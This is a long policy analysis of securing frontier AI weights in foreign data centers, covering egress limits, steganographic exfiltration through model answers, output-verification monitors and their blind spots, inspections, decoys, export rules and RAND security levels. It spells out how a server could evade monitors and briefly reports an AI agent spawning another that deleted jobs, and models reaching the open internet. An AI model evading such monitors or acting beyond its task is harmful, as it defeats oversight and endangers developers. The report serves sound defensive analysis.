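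Anthropic claimed less in its February 2026 risk report, which says the limits make stealing multi-terabyte weights slower and easier to detect. Employees also watch for computing jobs that use an unusual amount of outgoing bandwidth. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which Anthropic published at the end of August 2026, says the company has set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default and has reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to the weights.

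Neither the 2025 announcement nor the August update gives the size of the limits or the result of any test, so outsiders can't put Anthropic's numbers into the formula. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security writer's commentary on the company's second risk report, notes that egress limits are one of ten controls listed in that report. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without saying which. Some secrecy is sensible, since a thief who knew the limit could stay just below it.

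Anthropic says its protections are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or governments with novel methods of attack, the attackers a developer would worry about most in a foreign data center. It also expects protection to get harder as it adds computing power from providers whose security varies.

### Data hidden in the answers

A developer can't block all outgoing traffic, because the model has to answer its users. A compromised server can therefore hide the weights in the answers, a technique called steganography. Suppose the model is equally likely to continue a sentence with "big" or "large." The server could write "big" for a 0 and "large" for a 1. An accomplice posing as a customer could then read off the bits from an answer that would look normal to anyone else.

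An honest model also chooses at random among likely tokens, but a number called a seed determines the random choices. With the same weights, question and seed, it should choose the same tokens again. Rinberg and colleagues propose logging every question, answer and seed, and having a separate trusted server recompute a random sample. Because that server already has the finished answer, it can check all the tokens in one pass, which for short texts is typically three to five times more efficient than generating them.

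Even an uncompromised server can give different answers to the same prompt with the same random seed. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the total depends slightly on the order of addition, which can change with how busy the server is. If two tokens are almost tied, that small difference can change which one is picked. The researchers put one question to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed. At about 95% of the points in the answers there was only one continuation, and at almost all the others there were two. A thief can hide data in the choice between nearly tied tokens, because the variation looks like rounding error.

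To limit this, the verifier estimates how likely it is that rounding error produced each token. It classes a token as dangerous if rounding error is a very unlikely cause and the model ranked the token low among its choices. The researchers calculated the most information any thief could encode in tokens the verifier would accept. They tested four open models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters on 500 questions from a public collection of chatbot conversations.

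On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest of the four models, the limit was under 0.5% of what the traffic could otherwise carry, so a theft that would have taken a day would now take more than 200 days. The estimate is cautious in one respect, because a real thief would probably fall well short of the theoretical maximum. But a thief could also look for questions that produce more near-ties than ordinary conversation does.

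The paper gives two different false-alarm rates: below 10⁻², or 1%, in the abstract, and 10⁻²%, or 0.01%, in the main text. The rate applies to single tokens, so for answers of 500 tokens, 1% would mean five false flags per answer, and 0.01% would mean one in every 20 answers. Even at the lower rate, a service with 500 million such answers a day would get 25 million false flags a day if it checked them all.

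The verifier wouldn't need to check every message. If 1% of the messages contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. But the verifier still has to distinguish that message from honest ones with rounding errors. Rinberg and colleagues left each company to decide how to combine the flags and when to raise the alarm.

### A better alarm, and what still gets past it

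*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) gives a rule for when to raise the alarm. Keri Warr, who works at Anthropic, is an author on both papers.

Between 41% and 87% of honest answers contained at least one mismatch, depending on the model, so counting mismatches alone would not work. The new monitor instead measures how close the two tokens were, because a mismatch means little when they were nearly tied but is suspicious when one was the clear winner.

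The monitor keeps a running score of the evidence that the server is leaking. The score starts at 1, and after each answer the monitor multiplies it by 1 + λ(A − q). A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, and q is the highest plausible rate of such mismatches on an honest server. λ controls how much each answer changes the score, and the monitor sets it before seeing the answer. If q is 5% and λ is the largest allowed, which is 10 in this case, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 10.5 and a clean one halves it.

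If the server is honest, the bets at best break even on average, so the chance of ever turning $1 into $200 is at most 1 in 200. The monitor places seven such bets at once, each with a different definition of "suspicious," and raises the alarm when their average reaches $200. After an allowance for errors in estimating q, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, no matter how long the monitor runs.

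The researchers tested the monitor on four open models. In the simpler attack, where the compromised server did not know the seed, the monitor detected the attack in all 1,000 trial sequences for each model, after a median of 6 to 14 answers, and never raised a false alarm. They also tested the 2025 rule, set to raise the alarm at the first dangerous token. It missed this attack completely and raised the alarm on nearly every honest sequence. This was a harsh test, since Rinberg and colleagues had never suggested treating one token as proof.

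The stronger attack uses the seed to find the near-ties and hides data only there. On Qwen3-30B-A3B it carried 0.03 bits per token, and the monitor never detected it in sequences of 250 answers. At about four characters per token, a terabyte of text contains 250 billion tokens. If the model produced that much text a day and every answer carried hidden data, the thief would get a little under one gigabyte a day, close to the rate in the 1,000-day example above.

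A longer test might catch this attack. A service that produces 500 million answers a day generates 250 in less than a tenth of a second, so a longer test would take little time. The monitor would also need a better estimate of what honest servers do. The researchers used only 125 answers per model, so even a type of mismatch that never occurred in them could have a true rate of up to 5.6%. With 12,500 answers, that limit would fall to about 0.06%. More data would not remove the real rounding errors, which were common in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

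Output checking is much weaker against the theft of small secrets. At 0.03 bits per token, a compromised server could send out a 32-byte encryption key in about 17 answers of 500 tokens each. An operator who had already copied the encrypted disks could then decrypt the model. The 1,000 days of protection apply only to a thief who has to send the weights themselves through the answers.

All the published results come from laboratory tests on open models, although Rinberg and colleagues thank a colleague for insights from implementing the scheme in real-world settings. Both papers also assume that the verifier is honest and that the log records what the server sent, but the operator of a foreign data center could send one answer to the log and another to an accomplice. Rinberg and colleagues also exclude thieves with unrestricted physical access to the machines.

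The developer could run the verifier in the United States, where it has its own copy of the weights. But the verifier needs to see customers' questions and answers, and some customers chose the foreign data center to keep these in the country. Placing the verifier in the locked hall would satisfy those customers but would also put it within the host state's reach.

### How often inspectors would have to come

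An inspector in the hall can look for things that network monitoring can't detect, such as an extra cable or a device fitted inside a server. If each visit has a probability q of finding a breach, and the visits are independent, the chance that at least one of n visits finds it is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is one half, that chance is 75% for two visits and 97% for five.

The delay depends mostly on how often inspectors visit. With one visit every six years, roughly the average for CFIUS agreements in 2025, an inspector would take an average of 12 years to find a breach that began just after a visit, and nine years to find one that began at a random time. Monthly visits of the same quality would cut the 12-year average to two months.

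Real visits are not independent, because inspectors tend to use the same checklist each time and staff learn what is on it. If half of all breaches are obvious to an inspector and the other half are invisible, the average chance of detection, q, is still one half, but a hundred visits would find no more than the first. Sending different specialists with different tools would probably help more than sending people more often.

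An inspection can also find only what is still there. A hidden device may stay in place for months, but someone who copies the weights onto a drive may be gone in minutes, and an inspector who arrives a week later can only read the logs.

Opening servers at random can easily miss hidden devices. If 10 servers out of 1,000 contain a device, opening 50 at random finds at least one about 40% of the time. If only one server does, the chance is 5%, and a thief may need only one. Random checks are therefore useful mainly for keeping the operator's staff uncertain, and can't replace checking servers after unexplained shutdowns.

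Scher and Thiergart say governments could start physical inspections with security cameras immediately, while most of the technical methods they reviewed need years of research. They had in mind inspectors counting chips, which is easier than finding out whether someone has copied a file. In the survey by Gekker and colleagues, experts ranked protocols for auditing the security of AI companies and systems seventh among the most important things to develop, so inspectors who went to Abu Dhabi next year might have to write their own.

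### Logs, seals and decoys

A log kept in the United States is useful mainly because nobody in the data center can rewrite it. Rinberg and colleagues suggest computing a hash from each record, a short code that changes if the record does. Other systems would store these codes and compare them from time to time, so someone who altered an old entry would have to break into all of those systems too to hide the change.

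This protects only what the log recorded. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an incident in which an employee whose AI use was not logged set an AI agent to work on a cluster with very sensitive resources. That agent started another, which deleted many computing jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone, but if the agent had copied something instead, nothing would have been missing. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but can't confirm this because it has no record to check.

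A log can also stop without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap from May 2025 to April 2026. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. For a foreign data center, the developer could have each server send a test entry every minute and raise an alarm when one is missing. Ordinary network failures would cause some of these alarms.

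Good logs are very useful as proof after an incident, but searching them is slow. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic flagged 9.2 million stored transcripts for closer review after its models had reached the open internet during tests. Anthropic did not find an incident from January until August. A developer that discovered a theft seven months late might at least learn which model it had lost and how.

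Someone the developer trusts has to compare the tamper-evident seal on a server's case with a photograph kept in the developer's home country. A government could probably make a convincing replacement for a simple seal. Seals are more useful against technicians in a hurry, and for helping inspectors decide which servers to open first.

A decoy is a file that looks like model weights but that nobody needs for their work, so anyone who opens it has either made a mistake or is trying to steal the weights. Decoys should cause few false alarms once the developer has set its backup software to skip them. They are likely to work better against an outside intruder than against the operator's engineers, who can see which files the servers actually load. A fake password is harder for the host to interfere with, because if it works only on the developer's key server in the United States, the alarm goes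 off there when someone tries it. There seems to be little public evidence of how well seals or decoys work in AI data centers.

### Recognizing a stolen model

Before releasing a model, the developer could train it to give odd answers to a few secret questions, which would serve as a fingerprint. If a thief then offered the model to the public, the developer could ask it those questions as a customer. If an unrelated model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving each odd answer, and the chances were independent, it would have a one in a billion chance of matching three. The thief might remove the fingerprint with further training, especially if an insider had revealed the questions.

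The developer can also test a rival's online service without access to its computers. Rinberg and colleagues describe statistical tests that compare many of a service's answers with those of a known model. Researchers designed these tests to catch companies that serve a different model from the one they advertise. A close match between the rival's service and the developer's model would be a reason to investigate, but it wouldn't prove theft, because the rival could have trained its own model on the developer's answers.

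A developer can check for a fingerprint only by querying the suspected copy. A ministry that uses a stolen model to write malware or analyze intercepted messages has no reason to let outsiders query it. A public search that finds no copies is therefore weak evidence against commercial theft and almost no evidence against theft by a government.

### Who could run the checks, and who could defeat them

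| Method | Main use | Who should run it | How the host or operator could defeat it | Likely false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egress limit | Prevention and early warning | The developer, on its own network equipment | Another cable or a storage drive | Backups, updates and busy days |
| Output checking | Early warning | The developer, on a separate trusted server | False logs, or an exit that avoids the log | Rounding errors |
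| Inspection | Proof, or early warning if frequent | The home state or the developer's specialists | Refusing visas, or hiding the evidence before a visit | Undocumented repairs |
| Logs kept at home | Early warning and proof | The developer, in the home state | Interfering with the equipment that writes them | Network failures and unusual but honest work |
| Seals | Proof | The developer's staff on site | Replacement seals | Accidental damage |
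| Decoys | Early warning | A small team at the developer | Learning which files are real | Backup software and curious staff |
| Fingerprints | Proof | The developer | Keeping the stolen model secret | Models trained on the developer's answers |

The developer could combine several of these measures so that a thief has to defeat them all. But someone who controls the building can avoid most of them, including the egress limit, the output checks and the network logs, by carrying the weights out on a storage drive. A guard who searches everyone leaving the hall would address this, if the guard worked for the developer and the host state did not interfere.

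The developer can measure how well its alarms work by staging a theft. Anthropic allowed a similar test of the system that monitors its own AI agents. A researcher from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system in early 2026 and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed.

The developer could test a data center in the Gulf by installing a terabyte of random numbers in place of the weights and hiring a team to get it out by any route, without telling the people who watch the alarms. If those people noticed 12 of 20 attempts, the best estimate of q would be 60%, with a plausible range of about 36% to 81%. This would be a rough figure, and a government might be better at stealing than the hired team.

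## Frontier AI hosted abroad since 2024: the terms set and what happened to them

American companies began putting advanced AI chips in the Gulf under negotiated security terms in 2024, so there is now a short record of frontier AI being hosted abroad. The terms have changed several times, and most concern chips. The table shows what American rules required for chips going to G42 and Microsoft in the United Arab Emirates, and for closed weights, which a developer keeps private.

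| Period | Chips for G42 and Microsoft in the Emirates | Closed weights sent there |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | License, with security conditions | No specific control |
| January to May 2025 | The same, with new limits due in May | A licensing rule due to apply from May |
| May 2025 to July 2026 | License, with security and reporting duties | The rule stayed on the books but nobody enforced it; a separate order covered two Anthropic models for 18 days |
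| July to November 2026 | No license | The same unenforced rule |
| Since November 19, 2026 | No license, unless the chips will serve large Chinese customers | No specific control |

### Microsoft and G42

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, is also the Emirati national security adviser. The two companies backed the deal with a binding assurance agreement, which they drew up in consultation with the US and Emirati governments. Outsiders know its terms mainly from the press. *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites reports that G42 may not use Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance and needs Microsoft's permission to share the technology with other governments or militaries. Pentagon contractors also audit the data centers for weaknesses that China could exploit.

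At the time, G42 and its subsidiary Khazna were building three data centers for Microsoft's cloud, with room for the equivalent of nearly 100,000 H100 chips. Microsoft would operate the data centers as a tenant of the Emirati companies, using them to run models rather than train them. A state-owned phone company, e&, held 40% of Khazna and was still working with Huawei on its own networks. CSIS does not report who may enter the server halls or who holds the encryption keys to any model there.

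In October 2024 a group of American scholars, including the four who wrote the paper, toured a 21-megawatt data center that G42 and Khazna had built for Microsoft. G42 showed them a list of its controls. The company had adopted more than 100 controls from a standard US government catalog, and it checked its customers, especially any that trained frontier models. The export licenses also required inspections, computer security monitoring, and reports of violations to the Commerce Department.

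G42 and Microsoft said that all this matched normal American commercial practice. The visitors saw nothing that contradicted this claim but could not verify it. On a tour, they could confirm that a building had guards and locked doors, but not that an alarm would go off if someone copied a terabyte of data. The Emirati government paid travel costs for some of the group but had no say in the paper, and CSIS paid for the research.

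If the companies were right, a model in Abu Dhabi was about as safe from ordinary criminals as one in Virginia. CSIS points out that commercial controls mostly address privacy and cybercrime, and that American data centers also fall short of what RAND thinks necessary against a determined state. The extra risk in Abu Dhabi comes from the host, because the same man could give orders both for the state and as the landlord's chairman. G42 also reportedly absorbed much of DarkMatter, the company behind Project Raven, after the 2019 scandal. A developer can't treat compelled access there as a remote possibility, though this doesn't show that G42 would misuse its position.

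G42 has a mixed record on its promises to break with China. The company said it had scrapped $1.7–2 billion of Chinese hardware, and Microsoft officials said their staff had watched workers remove Huawei equipment. But Bloomberg reported that G42's Chinese investments had gone to Lunate, a new Abu Dhabi fund that Sheikh Tahnoun also oversees.

G42's cloud subsidiary, Core42, uses confidential computing on Microsoft's platform so that foreign governments can't read Emirati data they obtain through an order to the cloud company. An American developer would want the same technology to protect its weights from the Emirates. Each side would rely on the chips to keep the other out, but the interposer attacks suggest that whoever controls the building has the advantage.

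### The security rule that never took effect

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the first American export control on model weights. The rule covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations, according to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a law firm's guide. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might average 40% of that, so 30,000 of them would take a little over three months to reach the threshold. The rule exempted published weights and any closed model less powerful than the best open one.

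The rule required a license to send covered weights to any country, with a broad exception. A company based in the United States or one of 18 listed allies could send its weights without a license to any country outside a group that included China and Russia, as long as the facility storing them met security standards. An American developer could therefore have hosted its best model in a compliant data center in Abu Dhabi. Without the exception, an application to send weights to the Emirates would probably have been denied.

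Data center companies could also apply for approved status, which let them import more chips. For a local company such as G42, the conditions covered:

- who owned the data center
- physical security
- the supply chain
- vetting of staff
- acceptable uses of the computing power

The company had to document all of this, file reports and undergo audits. An American company with approved status had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States. It could put no more than 25% outside the United States and the listed allies, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. Such a company with a million chips could have placed at most 70,000 in the Emirates.

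The 7% cap would have limited the leverage one host could gain over an American company, but it would have done little to protect the weights, because a handful of servers can hold a complete copy of a model. The security standards mattered much more, and they would have been the first American rules written for hosting weights abroad.

Companies were supposed to start complying with most of the rule on May 15, 2025. Baseline security duties for approved data centers would have followed on January 15, 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). On May 13, two days before the first deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so the security standards were never tested. Industry and several friendly governments had objected to the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim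 Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The administration promised a replacement, which came 18 months later and did not cover model weights.

### Chips for the Gulf

Even after the rule was dropped, older rules required a license for every sale of advanced chips to the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell processors for G42 and Humain, a Saudi AI company, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). The wording leaves some doubt about whether each company could buy 35,000 or the two had to share them, but 35,000 each is more likely. The article says the chips would fill a 100-megawatt data center in each country, and a shared total would mean nearly six kilowatts per processor, several times what a Blackwell chip uses.

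The Commerce Department attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements." These apparently included limits on remote access from China, but it is unclear whether any were meant to protect models.

The department was in a strong position to enforce its terms because G42 and Humain both wanted further shipments. G42 had earlier sought 100,000 chips a year, and Humain had talked of 600,000 over three years. But American officials used some of this leverage for other purposes, reportedly withholding approval until the United Arab Emirates fulfilled its promises to invest in the United States. By July 2026 G42 had received only a first batch of chips, of undisclosed size.

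### The July 2026 exemption

On July 10, 2026, the United States moved the Emirates into the same export category as its traditional allies. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), most Emirati companies still need a license for advanced AI chips. The exemption covers Emirati government agencies, G42, Core42 and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. For G42 and Core42, it expires on April 6, 2027. If they have not become American companies by then, they will have to apply to keep it.

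But these are the companies most likely to host a frontier model. The security and reporting duties came with the licenses, so they no longer apply to new shipments to these companies. The rule does not mention model weights. Since July, the main protections for a model in an Emirati data center have been the terms agreed by the developer and operator and the security they choose to pay for. Microsoft's assurance agreement with G42 presumably still applies, but it covers only their partnership.

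The administration justified the change mostly by citing the alliance with the Emirates, which had helped the United States against Iran and had more than $1 trillion invested in the American economy. The Federal Register also describes the country as a regional leader in controlling sensitive trade, and notes that an American export control officer works there with the local authorities. These trade controls are a reasonable argument for allowing chip exports but a much weaker one for hosting weights there, because weights don't pass through customs.

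Emirati officials had told the CSIS group that they accepted the purpose of the controls but resented having been put in the same category as Yemen and Pakistan. One objected to being "grouped with our crazy neighbors." They also wanted rules that would outlast a change of president. The UAE aims to get 20% of its non-oil economy from AI by 2031, and its law requires some data, such as health records, to stay in the country. A G42 executive complained that the cost of compliance was driving customers to less strict competitors, and wanted the United States to impose the same requirements on companies everywhere. The complaint is fair, but it also suggests that G42 would save money by relaxing its controls now that it has fewer duties.

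Microsoft executives argued that if American companies held back, Huawei would build the region's data centers instead. This is a serious argument for selling chips and cloud services, but a less persuasive one for putting the newest weights in Abu Dhabi, since customers there can use a model hosted in Virginia over the internet with a slight delay.

An article in Just Security questions whether the United States got much in return. The Emirates seem to have made no new security commitments, and the American government now has less information about what happens in their data centers and less authority to intervene. The article warns that model weights may be easier to steal as a result. It also mentions a possible conflict of interest, because Sheikh Tahnoun had bought a stake worth $500 million in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of President Trump and his Middle East envoy,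 Steve Witkoff. Nobody has shown that the purchase affected the decision.

The critics are probably right that the government gave up a useful tool, though it is hard to say how useful without knowing the license terms. The government keeps some of that tool because the exemption expires in April 2027. G42 will want to keep the exemption, so the Commerce Department could ask for better security then. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. This would give American courts more power over the owner, but the data centers would still be on Emirati soil.

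### Rented computing and the Megaspeed inquiry

A Chinese company that can't buy advanced American chips may be able to rent them in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, is trying to close this gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule filed on November 16. Since November 19, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to any data center they know will provide a lot of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. A data center that takes on such customers later also needs a license. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

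Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance," the measure of chip power in the export rules. An H100 counts for roughly 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. The rule counts data centers that work as a single system together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a large customer between two sites. Data centers that already had such customers must get a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or face restrictions on future chips.

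The November rule restores part of what the Emirates' exemption removed. Under the July rule, approved companies must still obey controls based on the chips' intended use, and the November rule is one such control. G42 can therefore buy chips for its own business without a license, but it probably needs one to buy chips for a large cluster that it will rent to a Chinese company. The older duties to secure the building and report on it have not returned.

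The same rule requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a higher risk that buyers will send the chips elsewhere. American companies are exempt if the exporter files reports. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to the scandal around Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive.

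Part of that scandal concerned Megaspeed, a Chinese company that bought Nvidia's chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Megaspeed and Nvidia made deals worth $12 billion and that some of the chips may have gone to China. At roughly $40,000 each, $12 billion would buy 300,000 chips. American policymakers are still looking into the matter, and the public doesn't know whether any chips are missing.

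Other chips may also have been exported without a valid license. The abandoned 2025 rule had moved an older license requirement, covering the foreign branches of Chinese companies, into a section that the government then said it would not enforce. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) did not confirm that the requirement still applied until May 31, 2026. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS’s new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026), data centers that might have received chips without a valid license could keep using them until further notice. This avoided punishing operators for confusion the government had helped to create, but it also shows that officials may hesitate to shut down a working data center even when its hardware should not be there.

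These cases are evidence of how slowly the government learns what has happened to American technology after it leaves the country. They are weak evidence of whether an operator such as G42 would steal a model, because they involve buyers who may have misstated where the chips were going or who would use them, whereas the owner of hosted weights chooses the location itself.

### The law on exporting weights

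The November rule also formally deleted most of the January 2025 rule, including the export category for model weights. No published American control now specifically covers sending closed weights abroad. A developer can apparently move its best model to Abu Dhabi without government approval, unless a general restriction applies, such as the ban on helping military intelligence agencies in China or Russia.

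The government can still stop a particular company by letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes how it did this to Anthropic. Another American company had warned officials of a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's new models. Users who bypassed the safeguards could get the models' help in finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before exporting Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 or giving any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

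Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. On June 26 the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5. The department withdrew the whole requirement on June 30, in a letter quoted by Cybersecurity News (2026), and Anthropic restored access the next day.

The order's legal basis was shaky. The department relied partly on its power to set interim controls on emerging technologies, and partly on a rule about military intelligence in a few named countries, although the order applied to foreigners everywhere. The department also treated using a model over the internet as an export, though it had advised in three earlier opinions that using software remotely was not one. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. An Anthropic customer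 with staff in Canada sued. Mayer Brown notes that the 2025 rule had at least been about weights, while in the letter the department claimed authority over the model itself.

Sending weights to a foreign server is a more conventional export than answering a question from a user in Canada, so a similar order aimed at hosting might be easier to defend in court. But it would probably come too late for a model that was already abroad. The June order controlled transfers and access, so it could have required Anthropic to stop serving the model from a foreign data center, but it is unclear whether it would have brought the weights back. The order also showed that a developer can shut down a model worldwide at very short notice.

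The government also makes informal requests. In June it asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. It later drew up a broader framework for advanced models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote in October that the framework was still unpublished, and that it was unclear which models it covered or whether it barred companies from sharing them with foreign governments. If the framework does bar such sharing, it might also affect hosting by G42, which has close ties to the Emirati state.

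The government's decisions that summer are hard to reconcile. In June it required a license for Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States to use the company's model. In July it let G42 buy unlimited chips for running American models and no longer required the earlier security conditions.

### Which weights are abroad

OpenAI is the clearest example in the Gulf. To offer its local GPT-5.2 service in the Emirates, it must keep the model's weights there, at least while the service is running. Its promise to customers specifies a region, but not whose building the servers are in or who can enter it.

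OpenAI also plans Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus. Under the plan announced in May 2025, G42 would build it, and OpenAI and Oracle would run it. As with Microsoft's data centers, the American operators would have an Emirati landlord. Satellite images suggested in July 2026 that construction was continuing despite the war with Iran.

It is less clear whether other developers' weights are hosted abroad. Anthropic offers Claude around the world, but this does not require any weights to leave the United States. Anthropic is not among the eight American companies exempt from chip licenses in the Emirates, though it could presumably rent servers there from one of them. Microsoft's Emirati data centers run its Azure cloud, which sells access to many companies' models, but CSIS does not name the models hosted there.

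There seems to be no public register of where closed models run, and now that the 2025 rule is gone, American export law gives developers little reason to report it. A register listing exact buildings would help attackers choose targets. A confidential report to the government naming each model, country and operator would avoid this problem, and officials would at least know which weights were at risk if a host state changed sides.

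### The Iranian strikes

Data centers in Bahrain and the Emirates were among Iran's first targets after the war began at the end of February 2026. Amazon's servers in both countries went offline in early March and were still down in July, when Iranian missiles hit the company's Bahrain sites again. Iran's Revolutionary Guards also released a video threatening Stargate UAE. These details come from Just Security, which does not report that anyone stole data or weights during the attacks.

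The strikes were a severe test of whether the service would survive, and it didn't. They barely tested whether weights would stay secret.

The weights could be at greater risk after the explosion than during it. The host's soldiers and salvage crews might handle the wreckage, as at the Intelsat crash site, while cameras and door locks might not work. The danger would be greater still during repairs, when the operator is rushing to bring in replacement servers and is least likely to inspect each one for an interposer.

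The war has also weakened the commercial case for building data centers in the Gulf. Just Security estimates that connecting a 100-megawatt data center took about 22 months in the Emirates before the war, compared with two years in the United States. With a six-month delay, 10% higher construction costs excluding computing equipment, and war insurance at 0.5% of the investment each year, the likely returns fall below those in the United States. Operators facing lower returns may be tempted to spend less on security, especially on the parts that customers can't see.

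### Two years without a known breach

No account of these deployments describes anyone stealing a frontier model from a foreign data center. This is weak evidence of security, because the record covers about two years, and the Moscow typewriter bugs and Microsoft's digital escorts both lasted several times longer than that before anyone exposed them.

Two years without a reported theft is only weak evidence that none happened. Suppose breaches take four years on average to come to light, with the same chance of discovery each month. A theft at the end of 2024 would then have only a 39% chance of being public by now (1 − e^(−2/4)), so someone who initially put the probability of such a theft at 20% should lower it to about 13%. A theft a year ago would have only a 22% chance of being public, so the lack of reports is even weaker evidence against one.

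The four-year average is a guess, and may be too pessimistic for commercial theft, since a stolen model might soon appear on the market. But a government that stole one would keep the theft secret. Some of the sites have been open for much less than two years, and the Gulf may not have held anything worth a major operation for most of that time. GPT-5.2 is an older model, and a patient intelligence service might wait for a better one.

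## Expert judgment: which models may be hosted where, and on what terms

Developers and governments rely heavily on specialists' judgment about how much protection a hosted model needs, because two years without a known theft can't settle the question. Most of the discussion uses a scale from RAND's 2024 study, which rates security measures by the strongest attacker they would probably stop.

### Five levels of attacker

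| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of the measures RAND lists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try every target at random | Passwords plus a second check, access logs |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centers |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Access only through software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of defense |
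| 4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | Confidential computing, output limits built into hardware, four layers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network except when serving users, eight layers |

RAND drew on published work and interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen worked at leading AI companies, another four had experience at them, and six were government security specialists. Experts scored how feasible each method of attack was for each type of attacker, then commented on the draft scores, some in workshops. The final scores are rough averages. Gifts from RAND's supporters paid for the study.

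The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2. They disagreed much more about levels 4 and 5, which concern the attackers that matter most in a foreign data center. Some thought the measures for level 3 would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. They also disagreed about whether caps on outgoing data work, and whether a developer has to limit access to the weights to a couple of dozen people.

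Because RAND's security levels mostly assume a foreign attacker working by stealth, measures that reach level 4 in Virginia might not reach it in Abu Dhabi. RAND thought in 2024 that nobody could yet reach level 5, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

### From a level to a standard

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues have begun turning level 5 into requirements that a company could build to. They lead the SL5 Task Force, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes as a project within a nonprofit. The group wants American developers to have the option of reaching level 5 by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the standard but don't necessarily endorse it.

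The draft assumes an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. It starts from a standard US government catalog of security controls and adds stricter ones. The developer's network has no connection to the outside world. The weights stay in an enclave on that network, inside a single building, where the machines run only approved code. A physical limit on outgoing data is meant to keep the weights inside even if every other defense fails, so staff who need to move more data than that have to carry encrypted disks. Two specially vetted custodians must always be present, and they escort everyone else.

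These rules suit a developer that uses a model for its own research. A model with no outside connection can't serve customers in the Gulf, and in the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) asked whether developers could keep running models for users at level 5. A data center serving the public could still adopt parts of the standard, such as the two custodians and the limit on outgoing data.

Some parts of the draft would work less well abroad. The company's own security chief certifies that the site meets the standard, so nobody outside the company would be there to catch an overly generous assessment. The draft also requires guards to respond to some alarms within five minutes, but in a foreign data center those guards might answer to the host state. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private vetting of staff may not be enough without government help.

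### Where the developers stand

In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were between finishing level 2 and reaching level 3. In December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two unnamed people, reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). If both estimates are about right, these companies still can't reliably keep out skilled government hackers, even at home.

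An incident in July 2026 supports the same conclusion. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) recounts how a security startup called Hacktron took over two OpenAI employees' accounts, and argues that developers should stop building more capable models until they can resist state hackers. The break-in is good evidence of weak account security but weaker evidence about the security of the weights, which should be much harder to reach than an employee's account.

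Companies have also been cautious about what they promise. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its security standard, which had previously excluded only the most sophisticated of those working for a state. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company later turned some commitments, including security measures based on RAND's levels, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that it might fall behind if its competitors did not make the same commitments. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now begins with those recommendations.

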